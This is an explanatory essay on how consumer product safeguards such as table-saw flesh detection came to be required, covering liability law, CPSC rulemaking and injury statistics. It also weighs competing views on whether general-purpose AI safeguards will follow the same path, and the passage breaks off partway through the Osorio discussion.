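# How long consumer product safeguards took, what forced them, and whether AI can follow the same path

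## What a safeguard is and how one comes to be required

A safeguard is a feature of a product that prevents an injury or makes it less severe. Examples include the cover over a saw blade, the switch that cuts power to a space heater when it falls over, the latch that keeps a microwave oven off while its door is open, and the airbag in a steering wheel. Engineers had working versions of many of these decades before makers had to fit them, and some products are still sold without safeguards that have worked for twenty years. Closing that gap depends partly on engineering and partly on courts, trade bodies and regulators. The same problem now comes up for general-purpose AI, meaning AI models that can do many kinds of task, including ones their makers did not plan for. Cars and power tools are the obvious precedent for anyone who wants safeguards on AI.

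A few types of safeguard recur. A guard is a physical barrier between a person and a hazard. An interlock stops a machine from running unless a safety condition is met, such as its door being closed. A dead-man control stops the machine when the operator lets go of it. Flesh detection senses when a person's body touches or nears a saw blade and stops or retracts the blade within milliseconds. US regulators call this active injury mitigation.

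### Remove, guard, warn

Safety engineers rank the ways of dealing with a hazard. The best is to remove it, as when a window blind is made without a cord that could strangle a child. If the product needs the hazard to work, as a saw needs its blade, the next best is to guard against it, and the last choice is to warn people about it.

The order reflects how much each measure depends on the person using the product. A warning works only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it every time. *Models for Protection Against Injury* (In Compliance Magazine) distinguishes personal safeguards, such as an oven mitt, from equipment safeguards, such as the casing around live wires. The maker controls the casing, but only the cook controls whether the mitt is used, so the article calls a warning "a poor substitute" for a safeguard fixed to the machine.

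Attaching a safeguard to a machine doesn't guarantee that it will protect the user, though, because people remove safeguards. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates most household products, noted in its proposed rule, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), that owners remove blade guards to see the cut better or to make cuts that the guard blocks. The manufacturers' trade group looked at accidents on saws with the newer, modular type of guard and found that over half of the users had removed it before the injury. It is therefore more useful to distinguish safeguards by whether they need the user to do anything. A seat belt protects only people who buckle it, but an airbag needs no decision from the driver, and flesh detection can still work when a saw's guard is off.

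### Four routes

A safeguard can become normal in four ways. The simplest is for manufacturers to add it voluntarily, because it sells or because they expect trouble if they don't. Competitors can still leave it out and charge less.

Makers can also agree on a voluntary standard, a set of technical requirements written by a private body such as the testing organisation UL. They have to follow it only where a law, a retailer or an insurer requires it. A voluntary standard can be nearly as effective as a law when big retailers refuse goods that fail it. But proposed requirements can be voted down. UL held ballots in 2015 and 2016 on adding flesh detection to its table saw standards. According to the CPSC, both failed, although its staff had supported them.

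The remaining routes are lawsuits and government rules. Both have tests of their own, and the tests explain a good deal of the delay.

### Suits over design

In product liability law, a design defect is a flaw in the design itself, shared by every unit sold. If one mower is defective because its design has no guard, every mower of that model is defective, so a design suit over one mower has implications for all of them. A suit over a bottle that burst because of a crack in the glass concerns only that bottle.

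For a long time such suits hardly existed. *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence* (Rothstein and Coleman, 2022) attributes this to the doctrine of privity, under which an injured person could generally sue only someone with whom they had a contract. People bought from shops, so they mostly couldn't sue the maker. New York's highest court largely abandoned the doctrine for negligence claims in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), and most other states followed over the next four decades. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a power tool, California's supreme court held makers liable for injuries from defective products even without proof of carelessness. The early cases after that mostly concerned manufacturing errors in individual units. Suits over deliberate design choices began to reach juries in greater numbers only in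 the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (Twerski and Henderson, 2009). So a maker that left out a safeguard that already worked in 1950 faced little threat of a lawsuit over it for about twenty years.

A modern design case centers on the alternative design, a safer design that the injured person says the maker could have used at reasonable cost. Twerski and Henderson report that in the great majority of US states, a claim gets to a jury only with plausible proof that such a design would have avoided or reduced the injury. They are not neutral, because they drafted the rule for the 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law, and their article is a ten-year review of how well it did. But their account fits what judges read to juries. In New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of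 model instructions, jurors weigh the safety gained from the proposed change against its costs and disadvantages, including any loss of usefulness and any new danger it creates.

Rothstein and Coleman illustrate this weighing of risk against usefulness with a lawn mower that has no safety guard. The chance of injury is weighed against the mower's lower price, lighter weight and easier handling. A longer version of the New Jersey instruction adds factors that judges may put to the jury when the facts call for them, such as how serious the foreseeable injuries are, whether users could avoid injury by taking care, and whether they already knew of the danger. The last two tend to help makers of obviously dangerous machines.

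A minority of states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. New Jersey reserves that test for obvious failures, like bicycle brakes that do not hold. One of its appeals courts found that a food slicer was not defective under the test even though it had no device to stop the blade when the guard was removed for cleaning, presumably because consumers expect a running blade to cut.

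In New Jersey, a maker has a complete defence if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product left its hands. The first working version of a safeguard therefore weakens the legal position of every maker in the trade, including those that did not invent it. They can still argue that the safeguard costs too much or spoils the product, but not that it is impossible. Courts compare a product with a safer version of the same kind of product, such as a saw without a brake with a saw that has one. Twerski and Henderson say that American courts have never held a maker liable on the ground that a whole category of product does more harm than good.

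A verdict compensates only the person who sued and does not require the manufacturer to redesign the product. Any pressure it puts on the rest of the industry comes from the expected cost of future lawsuits and from insurers, who can also estimate that cost.

### What the CPSC must find

Government rules bind everyone. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which opened in 1973, writes them for most household products. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes them for cars under separate legislation.

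The U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards* limits the CPSC's standards to performance requirements, warnings and instructions, so the agency may not simply order makers to install a particular device. A performance standard sets a result that the product must reach in a test and leaves the design to the maker. Under the proposed table saw standard, for example, a probe that stands in for a finger moves towards the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the blade may cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into the probe.

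Before it issues a rule, the Commission has to consider and make findings on the nature and degree of the risk, roughly how many products the rule would cover, how much the public needs them, what the rule would do to their usefulness, price and availability, and how to limit the damage to competition and manufacturing. Then come the findings without which, under the U.S. Code, there can be no rule at all:

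- The rule is reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury.
- It is in the public interest.
- If makers have already adopted a voluntary standard for the same risk, either that standard is unlikely to reduce the risk adequately or too few makers are likely to comply with it.
- The expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs.
- No less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

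An outright ban needs one more finding, that no feasible standard would protect the public.

The item on voluntary standards slows rulemaking the most. The Commission must generally rely on a voluntary standard that is adequate and likely to be widely followed, and it must drop a rulemaking already under way if the industry produces one. The standard counts only once it is final. Still, an industry can lawfully head off a federal rule by writing its own standard, and a regulator who thinks that standard is too weak has to show that it is. In practice, the regulator has to wait for products built to the standard to reach homes and then count the injuries.

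The statute calls for a proposal within twelve months of the opening notice, and a final rule or a withdrawal within sixty days of the proposal. The Commission can extend both deadlines for good cause. On table saws, it published the opening notice in October 2011 and the proposal in May 2017.

### Counting injuries

Several of those findings depend on knowing how many people a product injures. No US agency counts them all, but the CPSC estimates the number from a sample of hospital emergency departments called the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS).

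Each day, according to the CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions*, a coordinator at each hospital in the sample goes through the emergency department's records, picks out the injuries that involve products and gives each a product code, with one code for a walk-behind mower, say, and another for a riding mower. Every case then receives a weight, which is the number of injuries nationwide that it stands for. The CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* (2025) sets out the arithmetic. Statisticians sorted 4,723 hospitals into five groups, one for children's hospitals and four by number of emergency visits, and drew 100 hospitals from them. The weight of a case in a given month is

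weight = (N / n) × (n′ / r) × R

where N is the number of hospitals in the group, n the number drawn from it, n′ the number of those still eligible, r the number that actually reported that month, and R a correction for changes in the total number of emergency visits since the draw. The sample has 43 of the 2,984 small hospitals, so before the corrections one case at a small hospital counts as about 69 injuries. It has 8 of the 65 children's hospitals, so a case there counts as about 8.

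The national estimate is the sum of the weights. Because a different sample of hospitals would have given a different sum, the estimate comes with a coefficient of variation (CV), which expresses the likely sampling error as a fraction of the estimate. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × CV × the estimate. In the CPSC's example, an estimate of 100,000 with a CV of 0.09 gives an interval from 82,360 to 117,640. For heating, cooling and ventilation equipment in 2023, the 2,913 recorded cases gave an estimate of 115,849 injuries, with an interval from about 100,000 to 132,000. The agency treats an estimate as unstable if it is below 1,200, rests on fewer than 20 cases or has a CV above 33%.

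These wide margins make it hard to judge a safeguard. If injuries fell by a tenth in a year, the new figure would still be well within the old interval. A safeguard that appears only on new units, while the old ones stay in use, may well reduce injuries by less than that in its first few years.

NEISS records injuries associated with a product, whether or not the product caused them, so a heater's count can include people who tripped over it. Investigators complete follow-up investigations of about 750 of the roughly 450,000 product-related cases each year to learn what happened. NEISS also misses people who went to a family doctor or a clinic. The CPSC estimates those cases with a model that applies ratios to the emergency department counts, so its totals for a product can be well above the NEISS figure.

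The sample has also shrunk. It had 119 hospitals when the first version began recruiting in 1971. By July 2026 it had roughly 70, with none in 14 states (CPSC, 2026). The agency plans to have a replacement that collects electronic health records, NEISS-R, fully working by early 2027. *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026) reports that hospital lawyers dispute the agency's authority to demand records that identify patients. However that dispute is resolved, comparisons of injuries before and after the switch will need care.

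### Four dates

Comparing the histories of safeguards requires four dates: when someone documented the hazard, when a safeguard against it first worked, when a product with the safeguard first went on sale, and when nearly all new units had to have it. The adoption delay is the time from when the safeguard first worked to when nearly all new units had to have it.

Suppose surgeons report in 1950 that electric juice presses are crushing people's fingers. In 1958 an engineer builds a working cut-off. The first press with the cut-off goes on sale in 1964, and a federal rule requires it on nearly all new presses from 1983. The adoption delay is the 25 years from 1958 to 1983. It excludes the eight years before 1958 because there was no working cut-off to adopt. Nobody could buy a press with the cut-off for the first six years of the delay. For the remaining 19, such presses were on sale, but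 makers were not required to offer them.

Real dates are seldom this clear. People can disagree about whether a prototype "works", and a voluntary standard that every large retailer insists on may set the fourth date before any regulator acts. Injuries also continue after the fourth date because, under the U.S. Code, a CPSC standard applies only to products made after it takes effect. A juice press from 1982 could stay on a kitchen counter until 2000.

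## Four views on what produces safeguards and whether AI will follow

People who have fought over product safety disagree about why makers take so long to adopt safeguards, and so they give different advice about AI. Some trust lawsuits and customers to make companies add safeguards. Others think makers add costly safeguards only when the law requires it, while their opponents answer that legal mandates often do harm of their own. A newer argument is that general-purpose AI is too unlike saws and cars for their history to be much of a guide. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and several combine two.

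### Ordinary pressure is enough

The optimistic account is that makers fix dangerous products without a regulator having to order it. People get hurt, some of them sue, and customers hear about it, until fixing the product costs the maker less than leaving it alone.

Some safeguards seem to have come from industry. The National Consumers League, a campaign group, usually argues for mandates, yet its head, Sally Greenberg, credited "industry initiatives" for the voluntary standard on baby walkers and for hair dryers that no longer electrocute people, according to *Sally Greenberg presented product safety keynote address at ICPHSO annual conference* (2025). The National Commission on Product Safety, whose 1970 report led to the creation of the CPSC, thought that makers could, "with government stimulation", do more for safety than courts or regulators could. It pointed to safety glass and double-insulated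 power tools, as Greenberg recounts in *Comments of Sally Greenberg at the International Product Health and Safety Organization* (2012).

For AI, this view is held mainly by scholars of product liability. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, writes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that liability can "encourage safer design from the outset", because a maker that expects to pay for avoidable injuries will test its product and add precautions before selling it. She reads legal history as a series of adjustments to new technology, with AI as the next case. Cars led courts to abandon privity, and mass production led them to adopt strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness.

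Sharkey argues that lawsuits also produce information. Clinical trials can miss a risk that emerges only when a larger and more varied population takes the drug. The prospect of lawsuits pushes the maker to keep looking for such risks, and the regulator can use what the maker finds to tighten its requirements. She expects liability to do the same for AI while regulators still know too little to write good rules. She doesn't think lawsuits are enough, and also wants a review of AI before release, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

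The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, offers a purer version. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) summarises the institute's model bill for US states, which would hold frontier AI to the "commonsense product liability rules" that already cover cars and power tools. The bill defines the most powerful general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It voids contracts that shift a developer's liability onto smaller firms, and it lists factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a model is defective, including its human control mechanisms and its testing before release. The institute promises a strong incentive for safety "WITHOUT creating additional regulation".

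Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers should pay for harm their AI causes even if they were careful. The law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger this way, and Weil thinks it should treat frontier AI development the same way.

Mark Geistfeld, a colleague of Sharkey's, warns that a badly drawn rule could punish the developers who try hardest. His July 2026 article, summarised in The ALI Adviser, starts from the 1998 *Restatement*, which defines a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended. A maker intends an airbag to inflate when certain physical triggers occur, so an airbag that does this has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is still hurt. But a developer intends an AI filter to stop harmful content, so every harmful output that gets through counts as a malfunction, however good the filter is. Geistfeld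 calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would instead ask whether the filter performed more dangerously than adequately warned consumers would expect.

Economists have tested the general claim about liability, with mixed results. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), models predict that makers take too little care when buyers cannot see how safe a product is, so liability could help. But the empirical studies it surveys find that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety.

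### Makers act only when they must

Ralph Nader, whose campaign helped produce the federal auto safety law of 1966, opposes waiting for manufacturers to act on their own. He considers "voluntary compliance" another way of saying "leave it up to the auto companies". In *NHTSA's Past and Potential*, an essay for the law's fortieth anniversary, he wrote, "Regulation works, I repeat, regulation works." His main evidence is that deaths per hundred million vehicle miles fell from 5.6 to under 1.5. He gives much of the credit to federal standards, though roads and emergency medicine also improved over the same years. He also says that practical inventions by parts suppliers went unused because the car companies ignored them.

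The National Consumers League attributes this behaviour to competition. A maker that adds a safeguard bears a cost that its rivals avoid, so makers may leave out even cheap safeguards. Greenberg takes two examples from the National Commission on Product Safety. Aerosol can makers saved three and a half cents a can by leaving out valves that substantially reduced the risk of explosion, and soda bottlers saved a fifth of a cent a bottle by skipping a pressure test. Greenberg told the 2025 conference that trusting the market to sort out dangerous products is "living in a dream world". A rule that binds every maker removes the advantage of leaving the safeguard out.

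She is just as sceptical when makers say that a safer design is impossible. The grates of gas floor furnaces used to reach 300 to 350 degrees, and by the commission's count they had burned 300,000 children. A spokesman for the gas industry's laboratory said that a furnace with a grate cool enough to be safe could not heat a room. The commission then hired a firm, at short notice and for a modest fee, which produced three safer designs that worked. In one dispute after another, Greenberg has seen makers deny the injury figures, blame the users, call a redesign impractical and say that it costs too much. Under the three-part test she proposes, a maker should redesign a product if it shows a pattern of injury, a technology exists that would prevent the injury, and the cost is reasonable. Juries weigh similar questions in design defect cases, but Greenberg wants the test applied before anyone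 has to sue.

Her side also argues, against people who rely on lawsuits, that fear of lawsuits can keep a safeguard off the market. According to Greenberg, one manufacturer told the inventor of a flesh-detecting table saw that adopting his system would expose it to liability for all its saws without the system. CPSC commissioner Richard Trumka Jr. suspected the same motive in a statement attached to the CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023). Neither produced a company document to prove it. Greenberg had already concluded in *Table Saw Oral Hearing* (2017): "Industry has shown it will not act on its own, so the CPSC must."

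In *Robots Are Already Killing People*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer (2023) apply this argument to AI. They list disasters that had to happen before rules followed. The Grover Shoe Factory disaster of 1905 led to rules on steam boilers, the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911 to rules on sprinklers and emergency exits, and the loss of the *Titanic* in 1912 to rules on lifeboats. Before the boiler rules, companies had said that the machines were too complex to regulate in a hurry. For AI, they want governments to foresee the disaster and act first. They criticise OpenAI for reportedly lobbying European officials not to class models like ChatGPT as high risk, on the grounds that it did not intend them for high-risk uses. They say this is as if the *Titanic*'s owners had refused a lifeboat inspection because a "general purpose" ship could also sail in warm water.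 Their own examples show how hard it is to act first, since the rules came after the deaths in every case.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes its title from Nader's book on cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, with AUC standing for a common measure of a model's accuracy. The car industry's old slogan of engineering, education and enforcement drew attention away from vehicle design. Safety engineers came to focus on the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of the car, and seat belts now prevent much of that harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that AI developers similarly overlook sources of harm when they concentrate on making models more accurate. A more accurate image recognition system may make fewer mistakes and still do more harm, for instance by making surveillance easier.

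### Mandates can do more harm than good

Joseph Mohorovic, a CPSC commissioner, accepted nearly all the facts that campaigners for safer table saws put forward. Tens of thousands of people a year were hurting themselves on the blades, and flesh detection could make those injuries far less severe. He voted against requiring it because anyone who wanted such a saw could already buy one. The law lets the CPSC act only against unreasonable risks, and Mohorovic (2017), in *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic on the Commission's Proposed Mandatory Rule*, borrowed a definition of a reasonable one from David Pittle, one of the agency's first commissioners. Under Pittle's definition, a risk is reasonable if consumers

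- know about the danger, how likely it is and how bad it could be,
- have instructions for coping with it,
- cannot get the same benefits more safely for the same money or less,
- would not pay extra to reduce the danger, and
- accept it voluntarily.

Mohorovic found that table saws met every condition in Pittle's definition. The hazard of a spinning blade is obvious, and most buyers had chosen the cheaper saw. But Greenberg, whom Pittle mentored when he later worked at Consumer Reports, became one of the rule's most persistent supporters.

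Mohorovic worried partly about price. CPSC staff expected the price of the cheapest saws to rise from about $150 to $300 or more. He feared that some people would then build their own table saws out of circular saws, with no blade guard, and that the safety rule would therefore cause new injuries. He had no estimate of how many people would do so. But he objected most to the agency making the choice, and wrote that freedom of choice "must mean the freedom to make a 'wrong' choice".

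Peter Feldman, a later commissioner, focused on competition. The company that had asked for the rule held more than 100 patents related to the technology, and in 2023 Feldman objected that the CPSC did not know whether rivals could license them, or on what terms. At worst, he said, the rule would create a monopoly. Trumka replied that three companies had sold saws with such technology, and that the estimated net benefit of up to $2.32 billion a year already assumed licensing problems. By August 2025 Feldman was acting chairman, and the CPSC (2025) withdrew the proposal along with several others. He said the agency would not spend resources on rules that "diminish consumer choice".

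The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, backed the withdrawal a month later. Ferguson (2025), a letter to the White House budget office giving his own views and not the commission's, said the patent holder was "using rulemaking to eliminate competition". An FTC press release listed the proposal among regulations that hold competition back. Greenberg answered in the National Consumers League's *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards* that the proposal was technology neutral and that calling it anticompetitive was "a slap in the face" to injured people.

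Critics of mandates also expect people to be less careful with safer products. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars take more risks. Greenberg recalls that NHTSA later warned that rear-view cameras might give drivers "a false sense of security", and that manufacturers of saws raised the same objection to flesh detection.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the same distrust of new rules to AI and extends it to liability without fault. It argues that private insurance, which people already use for car accidents and medical bills, would handle unexpected harm from AI more efficiently. Insurance that people buy for themselves would compensate them after an injury but would not make the developer pay for causing it.

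### AI may be a different kind of problem

All these arguments rely on the assumption that society can recover from the injuries it learns from. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects that assumption for the most powerful AI. In his 2018 talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he said that learning from mistakes had given us "the seat belt and the airbag". He called that approach "a lousy strategy" for nuclear weapons or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do everything people can), because the first attempt may be the only one. He pointed instead to Apollo 11, whose engineers worked through what could go wrong before the launch.

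Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the liability bill. The two positions are compatible if liability deals with harms after which someone can still sue and someone can still pay. But the institute's summary of the bill also mentions a model that helps a terrorist build a bioweapon, and the damages from such an attack could exceed what any company can pay.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a more cautious version of the argument. It grants that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed institutions to manage their hazards. That record establishes "that improvement is possible", but not whether the safeguards on a particular AI system will be adequate. The paper does not predict a catastrophe.

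Other writers worry more about how varied the harms are. A table saw injures people in a few known ways, so regulators can test it with a probe in place of a finger. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, calls foundation models, the large models beneath most current AI systems, "polymathic and protean" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same model can answer a customer, write software or carry out a plan of its own. He finds product liability too narrow for this because it focuses on consumers' interests and fits poorly when a developer gives away a model's parameters or uses the model only internally. He prefers the older law of negligence, under which courts ask whether the developer took reasonable care.

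Yet Ramakrishnan doubts that any form of liability is enough on its own, and calls relying on it alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse." Society depends on developers to discover what their models might do, and a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to investigate, or not to publish what it finds. Sharkey, by contrast, expects lawsuits to bring information out. Ramakrishnan wants government or independent experts to check developers' work in advance, which is close to Nader's remedy, though his reasons differ.

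Engineers expect a car that passes a crash test at 100 kilometres an hour to withstand a crash at any lower speed, because they know which physical factors decide the result. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that nobody knows the equivalent factors for AI models, so a model can pass a test and still behave unsafely in daily use. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that policymakers designed many of their existing tools for predictive systems, such as those that score loan applications, and that generative models differ in their training, outputs and supply chains. The paper recommends regulating the uses and effects of AI, which would at least divide the problem into smaller ones.

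### Where the views part

Mohorovic's appeal to free choice rests on a value that no injury count can refute. Most of the other disagreements turn on questions of fact:

- Do safeguards spread without compulsion? Nader reports that half of all new vehicles already had electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, when NHTSA announced that it would require it. Someone who trusts ordinary pressure can point to the half that had it, and Nader to the half that did not.
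- Do mandates reduce injuries? An answer has to include the injuries that a rule causes, through homemade saws or riskier driving, and allow for any decline that had begun before the rule.
- Which pressure did the work? Lawsuits, voluntary standards and threats of regulation often arrive together. In the same speech in which Greenberg credited industry for the standard on baby walkers, she counted an 88% fall in walker injuries among the CPSC's successes.
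- Can a court trace harm from AI to a particular design and a particular maker? Families have begun to sue chatbot companies over suicides, and liability can only press on developers if such claims can succeed.
- Can anyone specify a safeguard for a general-purpose model and test whether it works? A performance standard needs a result to measure, as the saw proposal had in its 3.5 millimetres.
- Can anyone count the harm in time? Hospital samples work for injuries that happen thousands of times a year. They are no help with a disaster that has not yet happened once.

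## Does a working safeguard spread by itself? Flesh detection on table saws

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user feeds wood into it by hand. About 30,000 times a year in the United States, someone's hand touches the blade and needs emergency department treatment. In a closer study of the 2017 injuries, CPSC staff estimated that about one in ten was an amputation. A flesh-detection system that reduces most of these accidents to a nick has worked since 1999 and has been on sale since 2004. No US law has ever required it, so table saws are a good test of whether a working safeguard spreads by itself. This one mostly has not, and the reasons are disputed.

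### How flesh detection works

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented the best-known version and called it SawStop. It can distinguish flesh from wood because the human body conducts current and stores some charge, while dry wood hardly does either.

1. Electronics in the saw put a small electrical signal on the blade and monitor it continuously.
2. When skin touches the blade, the body draws off part of the signal, and the electronics register the change.
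3. The saw releases an aluminium brake into the spinning teeth, which stops the blade in about five milliseconds.
4. The blade drops below the table, out of reach of the hand.

The stop wrecks the brake and the blade, so the owner has to replace both, as the defence lawyer Nicholas Wheeler noted in The Verdict (2014).

Bosch's REAXX, a portable saw, also reacted to contact. It fired a small cartridge that pushed the blade below the table without braking it, so the blade survived. A system from the woodworking machinery maker Felder tries to act before contact. According to the CPSC, it surrounds the blade with an electric field that detects an approaching hand. Two strong electromagnets normally hold the blade's shaft in place. When a hand approaches, the system reverses their polarity, and they repel each other and throw the blade under the table within milliseconds. Felder sells this as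 an option on its most expensive sliding saw, and the performance claims come from its own marketing.

CPSC staff ran the agency's finger-probe test eleven times on each of the first two systems. They changed the probe's electrical properties between runs because people differ in how much charge their bodies store. The SawStop saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe and the Bosch saw cut 1.8 to 2.5, so all 22 cuts were within the 3.5-millimetre limit in the CPSC's proposed rule. UL's research puts the boundary between simple cuts, which usually heal without complications, and complex ones at 4 millimetres below the surface of the skin. The CPSC subtracted half a millimetre from that to set its limit, because the probe lacks the outer layer of skin.

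The staff also found that the cut gets deeper in proportion to the speed of the hand. In kickback, a common accident, the wood pinches the blade and the blade throws it back at the user. This can jerk a hand into the blade quickly, which makes the cut deeper. Flesh detection also does not stop the wood from flying.

### The licensing talks

Gass, who did not initially plan to make saws, formed a company in 2000, showed a prototype at a trade show that August and offered the big toolmakers a licence. The best account of what happened next is in the Fourth Circuit's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), a federal appeals ruling in a later suit by SawStop. Much of it repeats SawStop's complaint, which the judges had to assume was true at that stage of the case.

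SawStop asked for a royalty of about 8% of the wholesale price, and the makers at first responded favourably. Several ran technical studies with good results, Ryobi's lawyer wanted to adopt the system as fast as possible, and an employee of Black & Decker told Gass that a licence was "inevitable". Ryobi got as far as an agreement in January 2002, with a royalty starting at 3% that could rise to between 5% and 8%. When SawStop asked it to correct a small ambiguity in the text, Ryobi promised to do so and then stopped answering. Black & Decker offered 1% and wanted SawStop to take on liability for various risks.

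By June 2002 the main saw makers had all turned down flesh detection. That December, Gass asked UL to add it to its table saw standard, without success, and the next spring he petitioned the CPSC for a rule. In 2004 his company began selling its own saws.

### Why the makers said no

The makers raised several objections of varying merit, and the one they have pressed hardest is cost. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, warns in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that a requirement would more than double the cost of table saws and might drive some makers out of the market. Shop prices are a poor guide to the price of the safety system itself. In 2014, The Verdict reported, the cheapest SawStop cost $1,599, while Home Depot sold a table saw for $129 and had 13 models under $500. But that SawStop was a contractor saw, a much bigger machine than the portable "bench"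 saws at the bottom of the range.

Better figures came out in court, in a 2015 Middle District of Florida ruling, *Anderson v. Techtronic Industries North America, Inc*, in which the judge reviewed the evidence about one of Ryobi's bench saws. The company's engineering experts had told the jury that flesh detection would double the saw's weight and multiply its price by ten. In internal documents from 2001, the company had estimated that it would add less than $100 to the manufacturing cost and bring the retail price to $230. Engineers' estimates for products not yet mass-produced tend to be low, but Ryobi made these for its own use, before the lawsuits, and they are very hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase.

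Weight was a reasonable worry for a saw that a carpenter carries between jobs. But one of Ryobi's experts conceded that the saw would have weighed about 80 pounds, only slightly above the average for similar saws. The smallest SawStop now weighs 68 pounds. CPSC staff also attached a SawStop brake to a 33-pound battery saw and triggered it by remote control. The blade stopped at once and the saw jumped about an inch, undamaged. The test showed that a light frame could absorb the shock, although the staff did not build a complete system with detection and a retracting blade.

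The objection about false triggers has the least data behind it. Gass admitted under cross-examination that wet or pressure-treated wood can set off the brake when nobody has touched the blade. Each false trigger means replacing the brake and the blade, which would annoy a builder working outdoors far more than a hobbyist in a dry garage. Also, in 2001 nobody had used the system outside a demonstration, and SawStop itself thought it might take until 2008 to get it onto all table saws.

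The makers also disliked paying Gass. David Peot, a senior Ryobi engineer, testified in the Florida case that the company dropped the talks to develop a device that didn't need a licence from Gass. In 2003 several makers announced a joint venture to research blade safety, including skin sensing. One of Ryobi's experts said the original aim was a "really inexpensive" alternative. According to SawStop's complaint, the venture produced nothing.

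Gass has always believed the main reason was the fear of liability that Greenberg and Trumka also suspected. As long as no saw on the market had flesh detection, a maker could tell a jury that it was not practical. Once one maker adopted it, lawyers for injured people could point to that maker's saws in suits against all the others. The evidence that companies reasoned this way is suggestive. The Fourth Circuit's *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), a later ruling in the same suit, describes a talk that a Black & Decker representative gave to defence lawyers in February 2001 on how to keep evidence about SawStop out of injury trials. SawStop's vice president, who was in the audience, took the message to be that if nobody adopted the system, the industry could cite that as proof that it was not viable. This is an opponent's recollection of a speech, but the motive is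 plausible, and the judges treated it as real. The motive became much weaker in 2004, when SawStop began selling its own saws.

### Osorio v. One World

In April 2005, Carlos Osorio, a hardwood floor installer, was cutting a board lengthwise on a Ryobi bench saw when his left hand slipped into the blade. His employer had bought the saw at Home Depot for $179. Osorio was using neither the blade guard nor the rip fence, the rail that keeps a board straight. He sued Ryobi, by then part of One World Technologies, arguing that the saw should have had flesh detection. Gass testified for him that it would have added less than $150 to the price.

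After an eight-day trial in Boston in early 2010, the jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million. It also found him 35% at fault, which would ordinarily have cut the award to $975,000. But the jury had also found Ryobi liable for breach of warranty, the seller's unstated promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. In Massachusetts, an injured person's carelessness did not reduce damages on that claim, so Osorio kept the full amount.

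Ryobi appealed. The First Circuit's *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (2011) upheld the verdict and listed five factors that a Massachusetts jury weighs in judging a design:

- how grave the danger is,
- how likely it is to happen,
- whether a safer alternative design is mechanically feasible,
- what the improved design would cost, and
- what harm the change would do to the product and its buyers.

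The dispute was over the last three. The jury had heard hours of testimony on whether a small saw could withstand the force of the stop, and on the extra weight, false triggers and price. It had also heard that Ryobi was working on flesh detection with its competitors, which probably weakened the argument that the idea was impractical.

Ryobi said that Osorio had to prove an alternative design that was satisfactory on all these points. The court disagreed, holding that the factors should be balanced and that an injured person need not show that the safer design's benefits outweigh its cost. It cited a Massachusetts snowmobile case in which the plaintiff won without proposing any alternative. This standard is considerably easier on plaintiffs than the rule Twerski and Henderson report for most states, so Osorio might well have had a harder time elsewhere.

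Ryobi also argued that Osorio was attacking a whole class of product. A heavy, expensive safety system would mean the saw was no longer light and cheap, the company said, and courts do not let juries abolish product classes. It cited a ruling that a Volkswagen microbus was not defective just because it protected people less well in a crash than an ordinary car, since buyers had chosen it for its space and low cost. The court replied that a plaintiff attacks a whole class when he has no alternative design to offer, as when a smoker sued a cigarette maker on the theory that cigarettes do more harm than good, without suggesting how to make a safer one. Osorio had offered a safer saw, and both sides had argued about it at length.

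This settles the legal point but leaves an economic one open. An extra $150 would have nearly doubled the price of a $179 saw. Wheeler compared it to calling an $18,000 car defective because it lacks a $15,000 safety feature. On the other hand, if a low price were enough to make a product a class of its own, the maker of the cheapest version could never be at fault for leaving out anything that cost much. The sensible question is what the missing feature costs compared with the injuries it would prevent. John Graham, who had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, worked this out for a later case. His sum was

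cost of an average injury × chance of an injury over the saw's life × share of injuries prevented

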